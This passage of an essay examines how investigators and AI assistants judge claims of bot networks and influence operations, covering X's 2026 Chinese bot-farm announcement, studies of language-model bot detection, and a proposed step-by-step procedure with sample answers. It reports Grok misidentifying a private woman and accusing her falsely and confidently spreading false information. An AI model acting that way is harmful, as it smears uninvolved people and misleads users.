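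Such counts can almost entirely miss another kind of influence. MENA3's fake advocacy group, 10Votes81, had 2,244 followers, and its most successful tweet got 612 engagements. Yet several politicians thanked the group for endorsing them, including John Fetterman, then running for the Senate in Pennsylvania. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook. Genuine campaign groups listed it as a partner, and a Washington television station quoted it. None of this shows that the group changed any votes, but it had convinced politically active people that it was real, which the other networks mostly failed to do.

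Government reports seldom assess whether influence operations worked. In a declassified assessment of foreign activity before the midterms, ODNI (2022), the office that oversees US intelligence, stated that the agencies do not analyse American political processes or public opinion. They can report that Iran tried to influence an election, but it is not their job to assess whether Iran succeeded. When a report does not discuss an operation's effect, this does not mean that the government is hiding a large effect or that it found none.

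### X and the data center debate

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had investigated suspected Chinese accounts and found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. X said 200 of them had posted in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" over AI and energy policy in the United States. The posts claimed that data centers raise electricity prices and strain the grid, and some included cartoons of data center owners getting rich at the public's expense.

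X published a description of the posts and a few screenshots. It did not name the accounts or their operator, explain the link to China or give figures for reach, as TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted. It also did not describe what the other 199,800 accounts were doing, so nobody can tell whether the farm was especially interested in data centers. If more than one in a thousand ordinary American accounts also posted about data centers, the farm's accounts were less likely than ordinary ones to do so.

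Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, searched for the posts in an archive that keeps data from suspended X accounts, using #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash*, he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill said, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers."

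His search covered 59 of the 200 accounts, and the other 141 may have used different hashtags and reached more people. X could settle the matter by publishing those accounts, but it did not answer questions about reach. Its announcement had 3.2 million views, so many more people learned of the posts from that announcement than from the bots.

The link to China has better support than X gave in its statement. Linvill said that some of the posts had already appeared in a June report by OpenAI, and called the two sets "very, very clearly connected". OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who probably worked from China, wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of various Americans. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, the same group also targeted Chinese dissidents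 abroad, which fits a sponsor in Beijing better than a spammer. X did not explain whether it had found the accounts itself or begun with OpenAI's report, so the agreement between the two companies may be weaker evidence than it seems.

The theory that China was behind the opposition to data centers predated the announcement. In June, Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reported that independent researchers had found little evidence for it. Linvill said at the time that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centers. Members of Congress had already asked the FBI for a briefing.

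X's announcement attached a number to the theory. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* connected the announcement to congressional concern that Beijing was using data centers to divide Americans. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) claimed that China was having an effect, but the article called the opposition "very real" and noted that the campaigns OpenAI exposed in June had failed to catch on. OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an automated entry in an incident database, classed the episode as a harm to communities, though X had not reported that anyone saw the posts.

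Polls make it very unlikely that 200 accounts explain the opposition. In an early August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had just restricted data centers, said he had acted on what constituents told him and that none of it had anything to do with China. Some opponents may well have unknowingly repeated a Chinese post, but that does not make them bots or their complaints false.

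DiResta, who had worked on the 2022 analysis at Stanford, did not dispute that the farm existed. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), she objected to how little X had let others examine. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, had praised the announcement as a shift toward exposing propaganda. DiResta replied that Twitter used to do this routinely and also gave outsiders the posts. Her group at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. It sometimes found that the evidence did not support a platform's description, or that an alarming network had posted for months without an audience. She has a personal stake, since Rogers had accused her former project of censorship days earlier. But readers can check her main point, that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact, against the 2022 data.

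### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement arises because investigators have different data. Twitter had login records and could link MENA1 to Iran, while the Stanford analysts had posts and could only judge whether the content fitted that attribution. The tax authority had invoices that were missing from the intelligence notes, and these changed the understanding of the Romanian influencer campaign within weeks. When access to data is the cause, one more record may end the dispute, and the organization with the most direct evidence on the disputed fact usually deserves the most weight. TikTok is a better source than an intelligence agency on whether an account was fake, but not on who paid a Romanian influencer.

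**Different thresholds** can divide bodies that agree about the evidence. Suppose that acting on a false accusation does harm A, and failing to act on a true one does harm B. Acting makes sense when the probability of the accusation is above

A ÷ (A + B)

A platform that suspends an account by mistake can restore it. If wrongly suspending accounts does about as much harm as wrongly leaving them up, the platform should act once an accusation is more than 50% likely to be true. If wrongly cancelling an election is three times as harmful as letting a manipulated one stand, the threshold for a court is 75%. If an accusation is 60% likely to be true, the platform should therefore remove the accounts and the court should let the election go ahead. These values are illustrative, and the Romanian judges may have thought that a manipulated president would do more harm than a cancelled vote. They also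 had to decide before the run-off ended, so they could not wait for better evidence. An annulment or a takedown is therefore a decision made under pressure, and it adds nothing to the evidence the court or platform started with.

Investigators sometimes appear to disagree because they are answering different questions. X said that the posts could manipulate a debate and Linvill said that nobody had seen them, and both can be right. The European Commission could clear TikTok and a Romanian court could convict Peșchir without contradiction, because a platform can take reasonable precautions and still carry illegal payments. Journalists tend to report such results as a win for one side.

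**Political and commercial interest** is the hardest cause to weigh, because nearly everyone involved has one or the other. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. Musk owns X, and his AI businesses depend on data centers. TikTok had the opposite incentive in Romania, to make the manipulation look small and well controlled. An interest is a reason to ask what a company left out, but it does not show that the finding is false, and Linvill's check largely supported X's claim that the accounts existed. Admissions that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. X, for example, acknowledged that the debate was legitimate, and TikTok acknowledged that it was still removing large networks after Romanians had voted.

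Governments' interests also help explain why they name some operations and not others. Hedling and Ördén describe this decision as an "uncertainty loop". A government cannot measure how much harm an operation is doing at home or predict whether naming the culprit will reassure voters or look like an attack on the opposition. Abroad, an accusation may signal strength or reveal weakness. Each decision changes the situation and creates new risks, so officials may stay silent one month and accuse an actor the next on nearly the same evidence.

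A month before the 2016 American election, the Obama administration blamed Russia for hacking political emails, and critics later asked why it had not said more and sooner. Three weeks before the 2021 German election, Germany publicly accused Russian military intelligence of phishing attacks on its politicians. Romanian officials published their accusation after the first round of the 2024 presidential election had produced a winner they feared. The timing doesn't make the accusation false, but anyone who had relied on official attributions on the day of the first round would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

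## How an AI system should assess such a claim

People who see a bot accusation online can ask a chatbot whether it is true, and on X they can ask publicly by tagging Grok, xAI's chatbot. A chatbot usually has less evidence than investigators, who often disagree with each other, and it has to answer within seconds. Researchers have tested language models on parts of this task, and journalists have reported some of what happens when people rely on the answers.

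### How well language models spot bots

In the five-day experiment with 80 adaptive bots, La Gatta and colleagues also asked four language models to judge whether accounts were bots. None of the models had trained on these campaigns, just as a chatbot won't have trained on a new one. They were right between 48% and 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing, since a detector that called every account a bot was right 51% of the time. The larger of two Mistral models flagged nearly every account, while the smaller caught only 9% of the bots.

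Pooled reports from the human participants did better, at 64.5%. That figure is slightly generous, because the researchers gave more weight to participants who had proved good at spotting these same bots. Without the weighting, it was 58%. Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 86% of those with four, although only seven accounts had four. Participants filed their reports in private surveys, so one person's suspicion did not prompt another's, whereas on X many people may call an account a bot because someone else did first.

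Other tests have produced better scores under easier conditions. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, pooled the judgments of several language models and reached about 86% accuracy, wrongly flagging about 13% of genuine accounts. Half of their 2,000 accounts were bots. If only 5% had been, roughly three in four flagged accounts would have belonged to real people. This base-rate problem affects every bot detector. Scores also depend on the test data. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that one detector built on a language model correctly classified 90% of the accounts in one collection of AI-driven bots and 49% of those in another.

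The language models in the first two tests were fairly small and are now old. The assistants people use in late 2026 are far more capable and would probably judge profiles better. But a profile may not contain the answer, and even a more capable model cannot recover login records from a screenshot.

### How well software spots coordinated groups

Finding coordinated groups is a different task. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested several detectors on campaigns whose members they knew. They collected messages from 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added invented channels whose posts a language model had written to push fictional stories.

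Detectors that look for identical text found copied posts perfectly, but did no better than chance once each channel posted its own paraphrase. Detectors that look for simultaneous posting failed once the channels spread their posts over six hours. The best method used a language model to convert each post into numbers that represent its meaning, so two posts with the same message match even if one is in Russian and the other in English. It found every campaign in which each channel pushed the story four times a day.

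The detector did much worse on quiet campaigns. When ten channels each pushed a vague story once a day in their own style, catching eight of them meant also flagging 16.6% of the genuine channels, or about 32 if all 195 were active. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the first two weeks of the Iran war.

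Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that the channels at most risk of being flagged are those that relay the same agencies or echo one another. These channels do resemble a campaign, and some may belong to one, since nobody knows the true status of every real channel. But software that looks for channels resembling one another will flag some political communities far more often than others, and which communities it flags most depends on the method.

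The pair also built a simulated Telegram in which language models played the ordinary channels. In two runs, 15 of these channels picked up the campaign's story and repeated it in their own words. The detector flagged 11 of the 15, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. The numbers are small, and flagging half of the others is already poor performance. Still, the result makes sense, because people persuaded by a campaign will repeat its claims.

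### What happens when people ask Grok

People use chatbots to settle arguments on X. Researchers estimated that users there sent Grok and Perplexity almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests between March and September 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, studied 41,735 exchanges with Grok from later that year. About 22% involved fact-checking, and in 19% the user wanted support for an argument. Some users asked Grok to review suspected trolls. One noticed that three accounts used the same unusual words and asked whether they were part of a botnet.

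Mei and colleagues do not measure how often Grok's verdicts on accounts were right, but other evidence is discouraging. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the start of the June 2025 war and found inaccurate and conflicting answers. Grok also had trouble telling whether accounts on X belonged to an official Iranian source. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists later breaking news stories about which Grok confidently spread false information.

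In July 2025 Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video screenshot, tagged a specific X account as hers, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Both the identification and the accusation appear to have been wrong. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the tagged account seems to belong to somebody else, and NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods.

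People also cite a chatbot's answer as evidence. A week before the 2026 midterms, fabricated sexual assault allegations against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, spread on X. In *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*, Unger (2026) wrote that Grok, Musk's AI, "knows" that Russian bots were behind the smears. His better evidence is a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that the deepfakes came from Russia. Grok has no investigators, so it is hard to see how it could have known who was responsible without reading NewsGuard's finding, in which case its agreement adds nothing.

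A chatbot's owner can also change its political answers. Before releasing a new version of Grok in July 2025, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train it on. PolitiFact found numerous falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that second-hand smoke does not exist. Users cannot inspect a chatbot's training, so an answer that sets out its evidence is much more useful to them than a verdict alone.

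### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should handle political disputes. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). One section is headed "Assume an objective point of view", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists "Do not lie" and "Protect people's privacy" among the rules. Under Anthropic's constitution, its Claude models should give balanced information on contested questions and use neutral terms instead of loaded ones.

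In October 2025 OpenAI published tests of political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes them as checking whether a model expresses its own political opinions, amplifies a user's charged language, or covers a contested topic from one side. "Bot army" is charged language, so the second check applies.

These rules and tests govern tone and balance more than accuracy, so a chatbot could pass all of them with a polite, even-handed answer that was wrong about the accounts. Whether a firm ran 200 fake accounts is a question of fact, and an objective answer doesn't have to treat both sides as equally credible. An assistant therefore needs a method for weighing the evidence as well as a neutral tone.

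### A procedure

The following steps take the methods of investigators and adapt them to an assistant that can read and search but has no private records.

1. **Split the claim into its five parts.** Fakeness, coordination, operator, sponsor and effect each need their own evidence, and users tend to ask about one part while holding evidence about another. In March 2026, RTÉ reported, X said that a man in Pakistan had been running 31 accounts that posted AI-generated war videos under names like "Iran War Monitor". That supports deception, coordination and an operator. It does not point to any government, and X's payments to popular accounts offer a simpler motive.

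2. **Find out who saw which evidence.** A platform sees logins, a bank sees payments, and a newspaper often sees only a press release. An assistant should look up what the best-placed body actually stated instead of relying on a headline.

3. **Count independent sources, not repetitions.** A search for a popular accusation may return fifty articles, all with an inherited attribution from one platform. An assistant has to trace them back until it reaches somebody who examined evidence. Another chatbot's answer does not count as a source, and neither does the assistant's own earlier answer.

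4. **Test the innocent explanation.** The useful comparison is between how often fake accounts show a trait and how often genuine ones do. If 60% of fake accounts and 20% of genuine ones in some debate are less than a year old, a new account is three times as suspicious as the average, in terms of odds. That still leaves it at about 14% if 5% of accounts are fake. Pantè and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they checked apparent cooperation between states against ordinary users, and the cooperation disappeared.

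5. **Apply the same threshold whichever side stands accused.** An assistant can test itself by swapping the parties' names and asking whether its answer would change. There is reason to worry that it would. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of a user's race, gender and age altered models' answers on politics, medicine and other subjects.

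6. **State a confidence level for each part.** One overall rating hides the difference between a well-documented network and a guess about who paid for it.

7. **Say what would change the answer.** This tells the user where to look next, and it exposes accusations that no evidence could ever count against. It also matters because platforms revise their findings, as Twitter did when it moved 228 accounts from Russia to Venezuela.

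8. **Keep an argument's merits apart from who repeats it.** X said that its Chinese bot farm had also amplified genuine American citizens, according to TechRadar. Those people did not become part of the operation when a bot reposted them, and their arguments became neither better nor worse.

The fifth step is difficult because applying the same detector and cut-off to everyone may not be fair. In the Telegram tests, this flagged 30% of the channels in one community and none in another. An assistant that relies on such a score needs to know how often the detector is wrong about the community in question. If nobody has measured that, the assistant should give the score little weight. Equal treatment can still lead to different conclusions. Meta had already traced fake Scottish accounts to Iran before the Iranian internet shutdowns, so it is legitimate to take a new accusation of the same kind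 more seriously.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose an assistant has worked through the evidence on a network and reached these estimates:

- The accounts are fake: 0.9.
- If they are fake, they are coordinated: 0.8.
- If they are fake and coordinated, the named firm runs them: 0.6.
- If the firm runs them, the named government sponsors it: 0.5.

Each estimate assumes that the ones above it are true, so the probability of the whole claim is their product:

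0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.216

Each of the four steps has at least a 50% chance of being true, but the full accusation has only about a 22% chance. Averaging the four probabilities would give 0.7 and make the case look fairly strong.

The remaining 78% is not the chance that the accounts are genuine. It covers several quite different situations.

| What is true | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
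| The accounts are genuine | 1 − 0.9 | 10% |
| They are fake but not coordinated | 0.9 × 0.2 | 18% |
| They are a fake network that somebody else runs | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 29% |
| The named firm runs them, but not for the named government | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 22% |
| The whole claim is true | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 22% |

If a user asks whether the government is running a bot army, an AI system should therefore say that there is probably a fake network, that the firm is the leading suspect but far from certain, and that the government's role is unproven. A one-word answer would mislead, because "yes" is probably wrong and "no" suggests that nothing is going on when there is a 72% chance of a coordinated fake network.

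The calculation also shows which new evidence would help most. If login records raised the operator estimate from 0.6 to 0.95, the whole claim would rise only to 34%, because the doubt about the sponsor would remain. For a four-part claim to be more likely than not, the geometric mean of the four estimates has to be above about 0.84.

The numbers in such a chain are judgments, so an assistant should not present 21.6% as a measurement. The method also gives the wrong result if each estimate is not conditional on the earlier parts being true. A contract in which a ministry orders a firm to run fake accounts would be evidence for four of the parts at once, so treating the parts as independent would understate the case.

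### What an assistant can look up

An assistant with search tools can do a good deal of an open-source investigator's routine work in a few minutes.

| Check | What it may show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact wording of a post | A campaign group, newsletter or news story that supplied the text | Search engines index few social media posts |
| Search platform and research reports for an account or website | An existing attribution and its precise wording | Takedown reports name few accounts |
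| Search for earlier copies of a profile picture | A picture taken from somebody else | An AI-generated picture may have no earlier copy |
| Look up archived domain records and company registers | Who owned a website or firm | Owners can hide their details, and registers don't name clients |
| Read the country label on an X account | The country or region where X places the account | The label can be wrong or out of date |

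The country label needs particular care because it looks authoritative. When X introduced it, Michigan Public (2025) noted that the company had not defined terms such as "based in" and "connected via". The Star's *The 'rough edges' of X's new feature have sewn chaos and confusion* (2025) reports that X updates the information on a delayed and randomised schedule to protect privacy, and that some users can choose to show only a region. Fortune (2025) reported that the label put Hank Green, an American author and YouTuber, in Japan, and found no evidence linking foreign states to the newly exposed accounts with patriotic American names.

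An assistant cannot see logins, devices, payments or private messages. It usually cannot collect the thousands of ordinary replies that would show whether a suspicious pattern is unusual, and it may not be able to open posts that a platform has removed. It should therefore tell the user which checks it ran and which it could not, so that the user can distinguish the result of a search from a guess made after reading a profile.

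### Why it should not unmask people

The same searches can lead from an anonymous account to a person's name. An old email address may turn up in a domain record, a profile picture on a company page, or an unusual phrase on a personal blog. An assistant should not use these clues to identify a private individual, even when a user is convinced that the account is a bot.

An assistant should be cautious about naming the person behind an account, partly because the question seldom requires a name. It can judge whether ten accounts look coordinated without finding out who owns any of them. A mistake would also harm somebody who is not part of the conversation and can't correct it. If an assistant answered 1,000 requests for a name each day and got 5% of them wrong, it would falsely accuse 50 people a day. Even a correct identification can do harm, since people use false names to avoid stalkers,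 employers and governments.

An account's owner may also have nothing to do with what it posts. The man in Pakistan was running 31 accounts, all of them hacked, so tracing the original owners would have led to his victims. Operations also use people's names without their knowledge, as the International Burke Institute did when it listed experts who had never heard of it.

This restriction does not cover people or companies that a court, a sanctions list or a published investigation has already named for their part in an operation. For example, an assistant can say that the EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency over Doppelganger. If a user has evidence against a private person, the assistant can suggest sending it to the platform or the police, who can check it against records the assistant doesn't have.

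### A user with screenshots of hostile replies

Suppose a user has posted in favour of a new bus lane and received a wave of angry replies. She uploads screenshots of 12 of them and asks the assistant to confirm that the mayor's opponents have sent bots. Four of the accounts have no photograph and a string of digits in their names. Three of the replies contain the same sentence. The assistant searches for the sentence and finds it in a leaflet that a residents' association published two days earlier. A good answer would be something like this:

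> I can't tell from these screenshots whether any of the accounts are fake. Plenty of real people have no photo and a username full of numbers. Three of the replies do share a sentence, but it comes from a leaflet that a residents' association put out on Monday, so I think people probably copied it from there, which would be ordinary campaigning. I found nothing that connects the replies to the mayor's opponents or suggests that anyone paid for them. I would be more suspicious if these accounts had also posted identical messages about unrelated subjects, or if most of them had joined on the same day. You can check both on their profiles. You can also report the accounts to the platform, which can see whether they share a device. Two of the replies ask where delivery vans will stop, and you may want to answer that regardless of who wrote them.

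The answer is short because the evidence is thin. It gives no percentages because 12 screenshots can't support that much precision. It also doesn't tell her that the accounts are genuine, since the assistant has no more evidence for that than for the opposite.

The user chose the screenshots, which limits what they can show. If she received 400 replies and picked the 12 nastiest, three that share a sentence would be a small part of the whole, and the supporters she left out might also be copying from a leaflet. Screenshots are also easy to edit, so an assistant should look for the original posts where it can.

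Different search results should produce a different answer. Suppose the sentence had appeared only in posts by 40 accounts that all advertised the same cryptocurrency last month. The assistant could then say that the accounts are very probably coordinated and probably fake. It would still have no evidence that the mayor's opponents were involved, because an operator who sells cryptocurrency promotion might work for anyone.

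### A user with a takedown report

Another user cites X's announcement of August 2026 about a Chinese bot farm that had posted against data centers. He wants the assistant to confirm that China is behind the campaign to stop a data center in his county. The assistant reads the announcement and the later reporting, then searches for anything that links the local group to the network and finds nothing. It could answer as follows:

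> X did announce this, and I have high confidence that the accounts were fake and worked together. A Clemson University researcher found posts by at least 59 of them in an archive. I have moderate confidence that the operators were in China, because he found a clear connection to a campaign that OpenAI had already traced to users probably based there. I have low confidence about whether the Chinese government directed it, since X published no evidence on that point. The posts the researcher found had no engagement, and I found nothing that connects them to the group in your county. Most Americans in a recent poll opposed having a data center nearby, so local opposition doesn't need a foreign explanation. I would look again if X published the full list of accounts or if records showed foreign money going to the group. The group's claim that the project will raise electricity bills is a separate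 question, which you could check against the utility's own forecasts.

This answer takes the platform's report seriously without overstating what it shows. The user has moved from "a Chinese network posted about data centers" to "the people who oppose this data center are Chinese agents", and the second claim needs evidence about those people. Even a much better takedown report, with named operators and a high confidence level, would be equally weak evidence for that claim.

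The answer gives moderate confidence to the operators' location because X, OpenAI and the Clemson researcher may not be three fully independent sources. OpenAI had its own logs, which could justify higher confidence, and a careful assistant could defend either rating if it explained why.

A protester might cite the same announcement to argue that technology companies invented a foreign plot. The assistant should give that user the same facts and confidence levels, including that the network was probably real.

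### Smearing real people and shielding real operations

An assistant can make two opposite mistakes, and people have already made both without AI. One is to accept an accusation on weak evidence. In November 2025, X's new country label placed the account of Gaza journalist Motasem Dalloul in Poland. Israel's foreign ministry cited the label to call him a fake journalist and wrote that "reporting from Gaza is fake & not reliable". Misbar (2025), an Arab fact-checking organisation, reported that the post reached nearly 2 million users. Dalloul was in Gaza, where Israeli attacks had killed his wife and two of his children, according to Middle East Eye's *Gaza journalist falsely accused of 'fake reporting' by Israel*. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani group, also rated the ministry's claim false. It quoted another Palestinian journalist, Muhammad Smiry, whose label showed Indonesia because a brother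 there had access to his account.

The opposite mistake occurred in South Korea in 2012, when the police announcement about the intelligence agent's computers falsely reassured some voters before the election.

A false accusation harms an identifiable person, who may lose an audience or, in a war, be put in danger, while a false reassurance harms everyone who goes on trusting the accounts, perhaps without anyone noticing. But an assistant is seldom the only safeguard against an operation. If it tells a user that the evidence is inconclusive, the platform can still investigate, whereas a person it wrongly calls a bot has nowhere to appeal. This justifies requiring stronger evidence to accuse a particular account than to warn that a network may be at work.

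One chatbot answer does little damage by itself. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. But an assistant gives the same kind of answer to thousands of people, so a small bias against one political community is repeated in every argument that community takes part in. A single answer can also reach many people if somebody with a large following quotes it, as Unger did.

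### Does caution help the operators?

Investigators of covert operations might reply that this procedure favours the people it is meant to expose, because operators deliberately hide their sponsors. If an assistant lowers its estimate at each missing link in the evidence, the best-hidden operation will get the mildest description, and those who defend or benefit from it can quote the assistant's doubts as proof of innocence.

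This objection is partly right. Some real sponsors will go unnamed for months or forever, and an assistant that followed the procedure in 2022 would have described Doppelganger as a Russia-based operation with an unknown client, two years before the FBI published the Kremlin meeting notes. But that description would have been correct and useful. The assistant could still have said confidently that the newspaper sites were clones, which was the most important thing for readers to know before sharing an article from one of them.

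People need less certainty to protect themselves than to accuse somebody. A 40% chance that an account is fake is enough reason not to repost its unsourced video, but not enough to tell its followers that it belongs to a foreign agent. An assistant can warn users about the account early and wait for stronger evidence before accusing anyone of running it.

Accusing too readily also helps operators. The Internet Research Agency boasted in 2018 that it decided elections, and an assistant that blamed Russia for every hostile reply would make that boast more believable. False accusations also help operators dismiss real evidence, since they can point to genuine people who were wrongly called bots.

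If an assistant used this procedure as an excuse for vagueness, it would do the harm the procedure's critics fear. When the evidence is strong, the assistant should answer plainly. The Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts, and South Korea's intelligence service secretly campaigned for a presidential candidate. Calling either of these findings "disputed" would be as inaccurate as calling a stranger a bot because her username contains digits.
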